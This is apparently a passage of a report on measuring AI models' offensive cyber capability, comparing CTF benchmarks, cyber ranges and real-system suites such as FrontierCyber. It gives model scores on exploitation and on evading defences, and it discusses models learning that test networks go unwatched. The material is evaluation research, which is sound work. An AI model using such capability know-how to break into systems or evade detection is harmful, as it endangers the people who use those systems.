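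A defended range would test whether a model can avoid detection, which ordinary CTF scores barely measure. But the result would depend on the defenders' skill, so scores from laboratories that hire different defenders wouldn't be comparable. Skilled defenders are also expensive to employ for hundreds of attempts. Automated defences would be cheaper and more consistent, but a model could learn their patterns.

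### Real systems without planted flaws

In ranges, as in CTF challenges, someone has planted the weaknesses and knows that a route to the goal exists. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* removes that assurance. It uses real phones, databases, browsers and other software, with a fixed starting point and goal, but nobody tells the model where to look. In one challenge, the model starts from an app with no special permissions and must get a file out of the phone's Downloads folder.

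FrontierCyber still uses a flag, a hidden value that confirms success, but it also records partial progress. For example, the testers install an app with a unique name on some phones. A web browser has no legitimate way to see which other apps are on the phone, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably bypassed one of the phone's protections.

Irregular ran FrontierCyber and its own suite of short, self-contained tasks, which it calls Atomic Challenges, on two successive OpenAI models.

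| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic, attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evading defences | 51% | 52% |
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

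On two of the three kinds of short task, Sol was already so close to the maximum that Astra could gain only 6 and 15 points. On FrontierCyber, Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. It also found several previously unknown flaws, including one that let it run its own code on the server of a widely used database. The short-task scores therefore did not show how much better Astra was at attacking real systems.

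The exception is evasion, where the score hardly rose despite having plenty of room to. Astra became much better at breaking in but not noticeably better at avoiding detection. If the same is true on defended networks, its lead over Sol there may be smaller than FrontierCyber suggests. This result is imprecise, however, because the Atomic suite has only 22 challenges.

Astra failed on every Elite challenge and most of the Medium and Hard ones. The Elite failures are harder to interpret than failures on a CTF because Elite challenges have no confirmed solution. A model may fail because it isn't good enough or because the target has no flaw that leads to the goal. The overall totals and the rates for the other tiers imply that the Elite tier is also small, with fewer than 30 of the 226 challenges.

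Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty tier before any model attempts it, and both models solved Hard challenges more often than Medium ones. Irregular recommends judging a model on the whole suite because the prediction for a single challenge can be wrong. The overall rise from 34 to 86 doesn't depend on the tiers being right.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A real intrusion often requires finding a weakness and then turning it into a working attack. CTF scores may predict success at one of these steps better than the other. Epoch AI examined the two steps separately in a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview.

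For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index includes several CTF sets, so it isn't an independent check on CTF scores. But much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from other tests, such as ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's ranges. Some early comparisons also used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that performed very close to GPT-5.5, which added to the impression that the two models were equally capable.

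The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and other models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security company AISLE reports that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. However, recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a large program.

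The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This could mean that earlier tools were nearly as good at finding flaws, or that curl had few left. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

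The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre also warns, in *When AI Leaves the Lab*, that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily translate into finding and fixing real flaws. For this work, teams from nine organisations used AI models to search public government code for a month. They spent £13,000 on tokens and reported 407 findings, including several critical weaknesses. The centre also says that many models at or near the frontier do about equally well at scanning code when people break the task down for them. In a similar exercise, AISI used frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform and fixed several real faults.

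Neither exercise published results by model, so they can't show whether CTF scores predict how well a model finds flaws. But if models near the frontier find flaws about equally well, a gap between their CTF scores will exaggerate the difference in what they can find. CTF scores can also understate differences in exploitation. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had almost identical CTF scores but differed greatly in how often they turned a known flaw into a working attack.

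### Exaggerated scores or a ceiling

Until early 2026, models did much better on CTF challenges than on networks. Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, but on AISI's company network it completed only half of the steps on average and never finished. Its success on Cybench's professional-level challenges therefore did not mean that it could attack a network as well as a professional.

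This doesn't prove that CTF training had inflated the scores, because small failure rates compound over a long attack. If a model gets past each of 32 steps 95% of the time, it completes the whole attack in only 19% of attempts. A model can therefore be excellent at single challenges and still usually fail on the network, even if it had no special training on CTFs. To show that training was responsible, an evaluator would need to compare models with equal CTF scores but different amounts of CTF training. The two open-weight models come closest to this, but nobody outside their developers knows how much CTF training they had. The data from this period slightly favour the view that CTF scores exaggerate how well models do on networks, but they don't identify the cause.

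Since April 2026, the evidence has favoured a ceiling on CTF scores for the strongest models. Mythos Preview could not improve on Opus 4.6's perfect Cybench score, but it averaged six more steps on the network and was the first model to finish the attack. Models then reached the ceiling on AISI's own harder suite too. AISI restricts each narrow task to 2.5 million tokens, partly because success rates without that restriction are too high for it to estimate how long a task the models can handle. The results for Sol and Astra are the clearest evidence of a ceiling, because the same company tested both models on short tasks and on real systems.

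Both readings can be true, for different models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had not reached the top of AISI's narrow suite, and their scores overestimated their performance on the network. Frontier models had already reached the top, so their scores did not show how much they were still improving. The error changed sign in the same way in the earlier prediction-error example, where the evaluator first overestimated a model and later underestimated its successors.

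### When ranges become training goals

Ranges are now approaching saturation, as CTFs did before them. In AISI's more recent results, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly complete the 32-step network, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and Opus 5 has finished a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts. Some of that progress could come from training on similar networks, but OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed enough about their training tasks for outsiders to tell.

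A range can also serve as an RL environment, and it has one advantage over a CTF challenge for training because it can reward each completed step. Li's small model learned nothing from Cybench because only the final answer earned a reward. On a range, a model that completed three of 32 steps could earn three rewards and improve from there.

Cost is unlikely to stop a frontier developer from training models on ranges. Muzsai and colleagues used about 8,000 attempts to train their model on ciphers. AISI paid $85 for a long attempt with Opus 4.6, and at that price 8,000 attempts on a range would cost about $680,000. Most university groups couldn't afford that, but a frontier developer easily could, and its own computing costs are probably lower than the prices it charges.

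Once a developer trains a model on ranges, its range score has the same problem as a CTF score. The model may have learned that networks built for testing contain planted passwords, that there is always a way to the next machine, and that nobody is watching. AISI could build a new network for each evaluation, but it would still belong to the same task family unless AISI also changed those features. Range scores are an independent check on CTF scores only while developers don't train on similar ranges.

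FrontierCyber challenges could also become training tasks, since each has a fixed starting point and an automatic check. Individual challenges become less useful as tests over time, because a flaw that one model discovers becomes public after the vendor fixes it. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time. A June result for one model is not comparable to a September result for another, even on identical challenges.

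Training on real systems would distort the results less than training on puzzles, because much of what the model learned would also work outside the test. A model that had practised on hundreds of current databases and phones really would be more dangerous to the people who use them. Its score could still mislead an evaluator about other kinds of target, or about targets that someone is defending.
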